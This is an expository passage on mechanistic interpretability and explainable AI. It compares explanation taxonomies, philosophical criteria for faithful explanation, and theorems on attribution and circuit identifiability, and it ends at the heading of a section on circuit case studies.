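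Speith recommends judging a scheme by its purpose, which reveals the remaining fault in this one. Molnar's labels do work well for choosing a method, even for a transformer. Someone who can only send text to a commercial model and read its output scores can compute Shapley values but none of the other seven explanations, as the label "model-agnostic" indicates.

The labels are much less useful for identifying what a method explains, and readers may infer too much from them. Speith observes that model-specific methods tend to represent a model more faithfully than model-agnostic ones because they exploit its internals, though he stresses that faithfulness is a matter of degree. The experiments on attention show that it is unsafe to rely on this tendency in a particular case, because attention weights are internals but can be a poor guide to what the model used. More careful labelling would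 not help, because the label is already correct. By timing and access, seven of the eight explanations are post-hoc and model-specific, whether they show where a head attended, what a layer contains or which steps produced "Anna".

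## What philosophers say each kind of explanation explains

To tell apart explanations with the same textbook labels, a reader needs to know what each one explains and what would make it true. Someone who wonders why GPT-2 Small completed the sentence about the keys with "Anna" may want to know which words the answer depended on, or how the model finds the right name in any sentence of that pattern. Shapley values for the tokens could correctly answer the question about words but would explain almost nothing about how the model finds names.

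### Three threads of research

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers, divides the field by what people were trying to find out. In one thread, researchers build models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees and linear models. In the second, which developed alongside large neural networks, they ask why a model made a particular decision, using methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. In the third, which the review calls mechanistic, they ask how a model solved a general class of problems. This work rests on the hypothesis that networks generalise because they reuse the same computation across many inputs, which would give researchers something general to find.

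This division classifies purposes, so a method can appear under more than one. Shapley values, for example, are used both alongside small, readable models and to explain single decisions by large ones. The circuit for completing names, which was neither local nor global by Molnar's definitions, clearly fits this division because it explains how the model solves a class of problems.

Other cases fit less well. An attribution graph for one prompt explains a particular decision by tracing internal steps. The question "Why this decision?" can therefore be answered in terms of inputs or mechanism, and the three threads don't distinguish between them. Building a model to be interpretable is a way of making questions easier to answer, not a question about a model. Sharkey and colleagues also include building networks that are easier to take apart in their discussion of mechanistic research.

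### Transparency after training

An older division separates the kind of answer from the method more clearly. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information users can get from it. A post-hoc explanation can be useful without revealing the mechanism. For example, a diagnosis model might help a doctor by showing similar past cases.

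Molnar's "post-hoc" refers only to timing, whereas Lipton's also sets an expectation about content. The difference rarely shows in small models, because transparent models are usually made by restricting them before training. But there are examples of every combination of timing and content.

| | Shows how the model works | Gives other information about its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Built in during training | A sparse linear model | A product-rating model trained together with a model of review texts, whose top words serve as explanations |
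| Obtained after training | A circuit for completing names | LIME or a saliency map |

Mechanistic research belongs in the lower left cell, which has no name in the textbook division between "by design" and "post-hoc". Lipton saw this problem early and called his own division "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques try to uncover the significance of a model's parameters, an aim he grouped under transparency.

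Whether mechanistic work achieves transparency, as opposed to seeking it, depends on which of Lipton's three levels one has in mind.

- **Simulatability** requires that a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. No large transformer comes close. Lipton pointed out that big decision trees and linear models with very many inputs fail too, so he denied that such models are intrinsically interpretable.
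- **Decomposability** requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. This is what circuit research aims at, although it usually explains some of the parts and leaves the rest. Lipton added that the inputs must be meaningful, which disqualifies models with anonymous features. An SAE feature that nobody has yet managed to label is in much the same position as an anonymous column.
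- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training algorithm, for instance whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution. A circuit found in a finished model contributes nothing to this.

The claim that mechanistic work seeks transparency after training is therefore right about decomposability but wrong, or at least premature, about the other two levels.

Lipton also warned that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when someone optimises them to satisfy an audience. He compared this to university admissions, where officials may credit "leadership" for decisions that reflect discrimination. The warning applies to circuits too, since a tidy story about attention heads can persuade people before anyone has tested it. He recommended that researchers fix a definite objective and show that the explanation meets it.

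### Explaining a whole by its parts

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe most explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers develop many methods, identify situations in which people need explanations, and match methods to situations. Kästner and Crook grant that this works for many purposes. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and a rejected applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation what would have changed the decision. But they object that such results, even in combination, don't explain how the system works as a whole, and so give little help in predicting what it will do in a new situation.

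Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the inside of the model found neurons that respond to both images and text. This finding made it easy to explain the mistake, along with similar mistakes that nobody had yet seen.

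Kästner and Crook want what they call a "holistic" explanation, which they distinguish from the textbook's "global" one. A holistic explanation would capture a model's entire functional organisation: the relevant parts, what they do and how they work together. An ideal global method could produce one, but they know of no existing method that comes close. Partial dependence, for example, is global by Molnar's classification, but a temperature curve for bike rentals doesn't show the steps by which the model arrived at its predictions, so reading "global" as "complete" would overestimate what the curve explains.

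Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes how researchers could arrive at such an explanation. He draws on philosophers of science known as the new mechanists, who hold that explaining how something happens often explains why it happens. On their view, a mechanism consists of parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. To find a mechanism, researchers divide the system into parts and its behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), and assign each function to a part, which requires evidence that the part performs it (localisation). They can also rebuild the mechanism from what they believe they have learned (recomposition).

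Both papers illustrate this with the curve detectors that Chris Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each neuron in the early layers, the team generated an image that activated it strongly, then sorted the neurons into families by what they seemed to detect. They traced the curve neurons' connections back towards the input and found that detectors of simple striped patches fed line detectors, which combined with early curve detectors to form the later ones. To check whether the neurons detected curves in general or only a few particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial shapes and found that neither fill nor colour mattered. Finally, one researcher set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the supposed algorithm, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

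This is good evidence about curve detection but weak evidence that the method can explain a whole network. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, while Rabiza puts the full model at between five and six million, so the best-known success covers around 1% of a network that is tiny by current standards. Kästner and Crook present it as a proof of principle. Rabiza is more cautious and suggests that small, localised mechanisms may be the best we can hope for, as in neuroscience. In these papers, functional understanding of the whole network is still a goal.

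According to Kästner and Crook, mechanistic research differs from the rest of explainable AI more in how researchers coordinate their methods, using each result to form the next hypothesis, than in the methods themselves. Rabiza counts saliency maps among the tools for decomposition. The same map can be the finished explanation in one study and an early clue in another, and no classification of methods will record that difference.

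### Objections to the mechanistic programme

The obvious worry is size, since nobody can inspect GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one at a time. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to, because patterns recur. Many neurons in InceptionV1, for instance, are rotated copies of one another, so a single description covers a whole family. To the objection that networks may not divide into parts with separate functions, they answer that decomposability is a matter of degree and that only serious attempts will show how far it goes. Rabiza, who is less sure, notes that complex networks often resemble systems in which every component's behaviour depends heavily on many others. Where decomposition fails, he recommends considering topological explanations, which appeal to the overall pattern of connections. These replies make it reasonable to try decomposing a large language model, but they don't guarantee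 success.

Rabiza also considers whether a neural network is a mechanism at all. Strict mechanists expect a complete explanation to include the physical parts, but an attention head is mathematics that a chip simulates through matrix operations. He answers that an explanation in terms of attention heads is a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out the physical detail on purpose. A sketch seems sufficient here, since patching a head's output has the same effect on "Anna" whatever chip runs the model.

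A further limit, harder to dismiss, is that decomposition supports knowledge of a system's components and their relations but does not guarantee knowledge of the high-level rules that the whole system follows. Rabiza takes this distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who calls the first kind of knowledge structural transparency and the second algorithmic transparency. (Lipton used the latter term for the behaviour of the training procedure.) A researcher could label every head correctly and still be unable to state what procedure the heads carry out together.

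Other critics reject the whole programme. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) contends that years of effort have produced no insight into AI behaviour, and blames a flawed foundational assumption. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) answer the related charge that the field is reductionist. They point out that mechanisms nest inside one another. An account of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a single activity, but the firing has its own mechanism, which involves ion channels. Researchers can study the higher level without treating the lower one as more real. This answers the philosophical charge, but case studies are needed to answer the complaint about poor results.

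### What would make an explanation true

A circuit that reproduces the model's outputs could still be the wrong explanation, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For the sentence about the keys, one procedure looks for the name that has occurred only once. Another collects all the names and strikes out any that has occurred twice. Both procedures produce "Anna" because the sentence has two names and one of them is repeated.

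Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. The latter also requires the intermediate steps to agree. Let xᵢ be the model's activations at layer i, and let sᵢ be the activations that the explanation implies for that layer. The explanation is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that

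sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i and every input in the set

The two procedures for finding "Anna" imply different intermediate states, so this test could distinguish them. But the English phrase "Look for the name that occurred once" implies no activations until a researcher specifies how the model would represent each step. The researcher must also decide how closely the implied activations have to match the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and approvingly quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision".

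They then define mechanistic interpretability by four properties of its explanations. An explanation must be about the network rather than the larger product around it, which may include tools and several models. It must be "ontic", meaning that the things it mentions exist in the network. It must also trace a causal chain without gaps and be falsifiable. Unlike the textbook labels, these properties restrict what an explanation is about and what could show it to be wrong. LIME, for example, fails the ontic requirement because the weights of its simple model don't exist in the model it explains.

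#### Explanatory pluralism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a model's behaviour on given inputs has one ideal explanation, which lies in its internal structure. Williams and colleagues, who include Søgaard, doubt that networks have a single correct decomposition. Their main example is feature splitting, in which an SAE may find one broad feature or several narrower ones depending on the researcher's settings, with no principled way to choose between them. This is a defect if one true list of features exists, but Williams and colleagues suggest that it may be no more troubling than biologists studying organs, cells and molecules. They are explanatory pluralists, who think science often needs several models that divide up the same subject differently and serve different aims. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and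 intervention.

Under pluralism, an explanation can still be wrong. Researchers choose which level to describe based on their purpose, but that purpose doesn't affect whether the description is correct. If a researcher predicts that suppressing a broad feature will change the model's answer, and the answer stays the same, the prediction was false whatever the researcher's purpose.

The two camps also agree in part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and goals of the person who wants it, and that a safety guarantee needs more precision than rough steering. In a sequel, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they recommend comparing explanations by several "virtues", which they take to be reliable signs of truth. The camps still dispute whether one description underlies all the useful ones. Experimenters can leave that question open if they state the level,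 the inputs and the measure of closeness they used.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Williams and colleagues observe that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. The meaning of "feature importance" depends on which sense of "feature" is intended.

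Suppose GPT-2 Small is given the prompt "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" and assigns "Anna" a probability of 0.70 as the next word. An analyst replaces the second "Tom" with "Anna". The sensible next word is now "Tom", and the probability of "Anna" falls to 0.05. The second "Tom" has an importance of 0.65 if importance is measured by this drop.

Now suppose an SAE has found a direction that is active at the final "to" when a name has occurred twice, and somebody has labelled it "repeated name". The analyst restores the original sentence, sets the strength of this direction to zero and lets the model finish its computation. The probability of "Anna" falls to 0.40, so the direction has an importance of 0.30.

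Both numbers are drops in the same probability, and a paper could report either as feature importance. But the 0.65 comes from comparing two sentences and measures how the answer depends on the text, while the 0.30 comes from comparing two ways of processing a single sentence and measures how the answer depends on one internal state. It therefore makes no sense to conclude that the word matters about twice as much as the repetition. The analyst also can't attribute the 0.30 to a particular word, because the direction responds to the two occurrences of "Tom" together.

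The analyst can now also be wrong about the vehicle's content. Anyone can see which word received the 0.65, but the 0.30 belongs to the vehicle, and "repeated name" is a hypothesis about its content. If the direction responds only to repeated men's names, the measurement is still correct, but the conclusion that repetition matters is false. The analyst could test this with sentences in which "Maria" occurs twice.

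Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. Applied to this example, they are:

- **Information:** a probe can tell from the activations whether a name has been repeated.
- **Use:** the model completes such sentences less well when a researcher removes that information.
- **Misrepresentation:** inserting the information into a run where no name is repeated makes the model respond as if one were.

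The importance score of 0.30 is relevant only to the use condition. Classical feature importance never had to meet the other conditions, because a token or a column can be an input without representing anything.

Neglecting such conditions has already led researchers to overstate their findings. In an example from Williams and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets and intervened on the activations to see whether the outputs changed accordingly. This is the best evidence Williams and colleagues give for the claim in their paper's title, because a conceptual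 objection led to a different experiment.

### Classical standards that carry over

In *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) proposed three standards for judging any interpretation. The first is the model's predictive accuracy. The second is descriptive accuracy, the degree to which a method "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine learning models". The third is relevancy, meaning that the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

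Descriptive accuracy still applies as an aim, but the suggested way of measuring it applies less well. A researcher generates data by a known rule, trains a model until it predicts almost perfectly, and checks whether the interpretation recovers the rule. This works for interpretations of the relationships between inputs and outputs, but a model can learn a rule by an unexpected method. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as combinations of waves. An interpretation that recovered the addition rule would pass the test without identifying the algorithm the model uses. For mechanistic claims, researchers need checks on the intermediate steps, such as patching or the hand-built curve detector.

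Murdoch and colleagues also ask for stability, and warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes under small, reasonable changes to the data or the model. This warning applies unchanged to SAE features. Their criticism of papers that show a few "cherry-picked" interpretations also applies, since it is easy to pick a handful of convincingly labeled features from the many thousands learned.

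Relevancy still applies, but to a different problem. For Murdoch and colleagues, interpretation extracts knowledge about the domain that the data describe, such as which genes interact. Mechanistic researchers usually want knowledge about the network itself, and their audience is mostly other researchers. Both the problem and the audience are legitimate, but accuracy alone doesn't make a circuit relevant to everyone. Kästner and Crook likewise regard the two kinds of research as complementary, partly because mechanistic work requires so many resources. For a user who only wants to know which word of a prompt to change, a token score is more useful than a circuit diagram.

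## What mathematical results show about inputs, outputs and internals

Token scores, like all model-agnostic explanations, depend only on a model's inputs and outputs. So if two models compute the same function, any model-agnostic method must give the same explanation for both, even if their internal steps have nothing in common.

Two models can compute the logical function AND in different ways, and the function is small enough to check this by hand. AND takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when both are 1. One model multiplies the inputs. The other adds them and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

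| Inputs | Output of the multiplying model | Sum inside the adding model | Output of the adding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose an analyst wants Shapley values for the output at (1,1). The analyst needs a baseline, an input that stands for "features absent", and chooses (0,0). If the first input switches on first, the output stays at 0. If it switches on second, the output rises from 0 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

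φ₁ = ½[f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½[f(1,1) − f(0,1)] = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5

By symmetry, the second input also gets 0.5. The formula contains only outputs, so the result is the same for both models. Someone who can patch internal values can easily tell the two models apart. In the adding model, replacing the sum of 2 with the sum of 1 from the input (1,0) changes the output from 1 to 0, while the multiplying model has no sum to replace.

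The two models agree only when their inputs are zeros and ones. When both inputs are 0.9, the multiplying model outputs 0.81 and the adding model outputs 1, so an analyst who is allowed to try fractions can tell them apart without looking inside. Someone who can only send text to a language model can't do the same, because text contains only whole tokens.

Besides hiding the mechanism, Shapley values don't show what would happen if one input changed, which is what a user is most likely to want to know. At (1,1), each input gets a value of 0.5 under AND, under OR (which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1) and under the average of the two inputs. Yet switching off one input takes the output to 0 under AND, leaves it at 1 under OR and halves it under the average.

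### An impossibility theorem for attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this loss is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the two.

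The user in the theorem tries to infer from one feature's attribution how the output behaves as that feature moves within some distance of its current value. The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around that value, and some of the baseline lies outside that range. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

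Under these assumptions, take any two local behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, such as "rising" and "falling". Any test based only on the attribution then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of accepting "rising" when the model rises, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the model falls. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

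An example with one feature shows why. Suppose an applicant who earns 50,000 gets a credit score of 0.5, and the baseline is an applicant who earns 20,000 and gets 0.2. Completeness requires the attribution of income to be 0.3, the difference between the two scores. In one model, the score rises steadily by 0.01 for each extra thousand. In another, it rises to 0.6 at an income of 40,000, then falls to 0.5 at 50,000 and 0.4 at 60,000. The attribution is 0.3 in both models, but a small increase in income would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second.

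The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary training might never produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images, where each pixel counted as a feature, no method was clearly better than guessing. These results suggest that the theorem is relevant to ordinarily trained models too. The paper also quotes a study of clinical trials in which researchers made an inference the theorem rules out. They took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no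 effect on survival.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods are correct, and gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes. It also doesn't affect the crude method of changing the feature, running the model again and recording the output, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the user has defined the task. That method is model-agnostic, whereas Integrated Gradients, which the theorem covers, needs the network's gradients. The problem arises from summarising a function by one number per feature, and the textbook's model-agnostic and model-specific categories both contain methods that do this.

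Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for continuous inputs and say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few values. A vocabulary has enough values, but "Anna" has no obvious neighbours, so a user must first decide which replacements count as small changes. The theorem covers only inputs, and applying gradient formulas to components inside a model raises separate questions. For the sentence about the keys, a user who wonders whether another name would change the answer can simply try one.

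### When the global explanation is easier to compute

Some explanations provide a guarantee instead of a score. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. For AND at (0,0), each input alone is a sufficient reason, since the output stays at 0 whatever the other input is. A global sufficient reason must guarantee the output in this way for every possible combination of input values. For AND, the only one is the set containing both inputs.

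In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved that the number of minimal sufficient reasons for a single prediction can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n features, while every function has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. They also worked out how hard it is to compute several kinds of explanation for three kinds of classifier.

| Question | Classifier | For one input | For all inputs |
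|---|---|---|---|
| Do some k features or fewer suffice? | Decision diagram | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| | Linear | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| | ReLU network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | Decision diagram | coNP-complete | Polynomial |
| | Linear | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| | ReLU network | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | Decision diagram | Polynomial | Polynomial |
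| | Linear | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| | ReLU network | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

The decision diagrams here generalise decision trees. A feature is necessary if every sufficient reason contains it, and redundant if no minimal sufficient reason does. "Polynomial" means the computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a polynomial method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Problems complete for Σ₂ᴾ or Π₂ᴾ are thought to be even harder.

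For linear classifiers, finding features that suffice to determine one prediction is much easier than checking whether a set suffices for all inputs, as intuition suggests. Each feature's value times its weight is its exact contribution to the prediction, so an analyst can add features, starting with the largest contributions, until they suffice. For trees and neural networks, the global problem is easier than the local one, because only one minimal set of features suffices for all inputs. An algorithm can start with all the features, try to drop them one at a time in any order, and always reach that set. For a neural network, this takes only one call per feature to a program that verifies sufficiency. For a single prediction, the same procedure can stop at a set that is much larger than the smallest one even though no feature can be dropped from it, so finding the smallest may require searching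 exponentially many candidates.

This is a reason not to treat local explanations in the textbook taxonomy as a modest option that takes little computation. It is less informative about transformers, because Bassan and colleagues analysed classifiers with binary inputs, although many of their results carry over to real-valued inputs, and their proofs don't cover attention layers. If transformers can represent the ReLU networks they studied without growing much larger, the hardness results would carry over, but the favourable ones would need new proofs.

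The favourable results might not be useful anyway. Nearly every position in a prompt affects a language model's next token in some text, so the unique global sufficient reason would probably be the entire prompt. "Global" in these theorems also means "for every possible input", which is much stricter than Molnar's average over a dataset.

Even a method that is model-agnostic by definition can depend heavily on the model in practice. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that how much computation exact Shapley values require depends on the SHAP variant, the type of model and the assumed data distribution. This is why programmers write special fast algorithms for trees and linear models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the search for provable guarantees to circuits, where the same guarantee can hold for many circuits.

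### One small network, thousands of explanations

Looking inside a model solves the problem of the two AND models, but it may still leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check the candidate explanations exhaustively. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable by the field's own criteria. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence determines it uniquely. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

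Many researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues did this by removing neurons and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Then they listed the logic gates that each neuron's activations could represent. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

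Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR has many formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results of each. They tested the matches with interchange interventions, a form of patching in which the network must respond to a swapped value exactly as the algorithm would. Both algorithms scored perfectly, and the researchers found 159 minimal ways to locate them in the network.

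Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to locate an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

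#### Replies

An engineer may not care that a network has several explanations if each one predicts what the network does and how to change it, and Méloux and colleagues accept this as a coherent position. They also concede that the networks they studied differ drastically from language models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one, because many circuits in their experiments were equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Suppose the output is "A or B", where A and B are two internal parts, and both happen to be on. Keeping either part alone preserves the output. The two resulting circuits are symmetric, so no preference for simplicity can decide between them.

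A researcher can resolve the ambiguity by switching A and B on and off in all four combinations. The output is 0 only when both are off, so the only explanation that fits is "A or B". The ambiguity arose because the earlier experiment tested only whether a part was enough by itself.

The paper generalises this by defining an interpretability task as a distribution of questions about the network, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error. A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest expected error. When at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but can't create new ones. Finding a network's single true algorithm, if it has one, therefore requires an identifiable task.

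#### The Rashomon effect

In *Methods Overview*, Molnar describes a problem that sounds the same, called the Rashomon effect. Several models often predict about equally well but have different interpretations, so it is unclear which model to interpret. The name comes from the 1950 film in which four incompatible accounts explain a murder equally well. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) applies it to circuits, because researchers can describe the same behaviour of a language model with different circuits depending on how they do the analysis.

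The two problems are similar, but choosing a model settles only the textbook one. If one regression predicts bike rentals from temperature and another does equally well from the season, the analyst doesn't know which one describes cyclists correctly. Once the analyst picks a model, though, nobody disputes its coefficients. With circuits, researchers can disagree about what the model computes even though the model is already fixed.

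### Alternative circuits in language models

Pretrained language models can also have several circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 handles indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. They searched for circuits that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. One circuit they found had 1,158 connections and another had 1,289. Both always ranked the correct name above the other name, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either circuit.

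In 20 runs of this search, the circuits had 11 connections in common. Even without the penalty, only 20 connections appeared in all 20 circuits. Chen and colleagues argue that this should be expected because every component adds to the residual stream, and there are so many possible subsets that many of them add up to nearly the same total. If the right name leads by a comfortable margin, a small difference in the total doesn't change the answer.

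They conclude that no single mechanism is privileged, but some of their own results complicate this. Starting from the 11 shared connections, they found a path of three that runs from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output. This path alone reached 86.7% accuracy. Deleting any one of the three connections from the full model barely affected accuracy, but deleting any two cut it to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit above 80% on the full mix of sentences, though they did find good ones for each order of the names separately ("Anna and Tom" or "Tom and Anna"). So the three connections together are nearly indispensable for the task as researchers usually define it, although no single one is.

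The criterion for success was also lenient, because a circuit only had to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues ran a different search method, Edge Pruning, under two criteria. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to pick the right name, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary. The stricter criterion reduced the disagreement between circuits, as in the "A or B" example, but did not remove it.

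#### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits can contain different connections and still carry out the same steps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", then later "A B C", and must produce "D". The study extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, an open family of language models, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

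To check whether the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The same tests detected the difference in these models. The researchers attribute what they found in the language models to the search algorithm, which prunes connections greedily and, when several would work, keeps whichever happens to score slightly higher.

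*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite. It varies seven defensible analysis choices and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Both results can be right, because changing token frequency is a much narrower variation than changing the analysis. A researcher who finds two different circuits therefore can't assume either that the model has two mechanisms or that the difference is harmless, and has to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

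The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Circuits show where a computation happens, but many researchers want to know which algorithm the network implements. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for judging this. An algorithm meets it if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. That part is rarely a single neuron, so researchers train an alignment map to find it. The map is a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, with separate coordinates for each step of the algorithm.

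Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network meets this standard for any algorithm if the map can be any reversible function and some fairly weak assumptions hold, for instance that different inputs lead to different activations. If the activations identify the input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's intermediate step itself, and the researcher then wrongly attributes that computation to the network. In one experiment, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for indirect object identification with 100% accuracy, although they couldn't do that task.

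Linear maps avoid this result, and most studies use them. But models seem to represent some features nonlinearly, so using only linear maps could miss real structure. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

Linear maps have since turned out to be unsafe too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let g be its activation, −2 for a man and +2 for a woman. Let n be the direction that the model really uses for grammatical number, −1 for singular and +1 for plural, so that a positive n produces "are" instead of "is". Now rotate these two axes by 45 degrees:

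u = (g + n)/√2 and v = (g − n)/√2

For "The man next to the counter", g is −2 and n is −1, which makes u = −3/√2 and v = −1/√2. For "The woman next to the counter", u is 1/√2. A researcher copies this value of u into the run about the man and leaves v alone. Converting back gives

n = (u − v)/√2 = (1/√2 + 1/√2)/√2 = 1

The model now writes "are". The experiment seems to show that gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The rotated coordinate combines a direction that carries information about the input with an unrelated direction that controls the output. The same team found such "parasite features" in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

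This weakens intervention as a test of what a model uses. A successful intervention shows that altering the activations changes the output, but the effect can travel by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. *The Dead Salmons* recommends repeating the analysis on a network with random weights, which is a sensible further check. This check would catch an overly flexible map, but it could miss a parasite feature, because such a feature can depend on directions that training has created.

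Some ambiguity is harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) considers methods that sort internal variables into the right groups but can't determine the order of the groups or the coordinates within each one. It proves that this ambiguity never changes the predicted effect of an intervention on the high-level description. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a high-level causal model without anyone proposing it first, provided that many low-level variables perform similar functions. Researchers would have to check such conditions for each language model they study, unless they train the model around an explanation whose form they have fixed in advance, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

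## Case studies of circuits, from one prompt to the whole model

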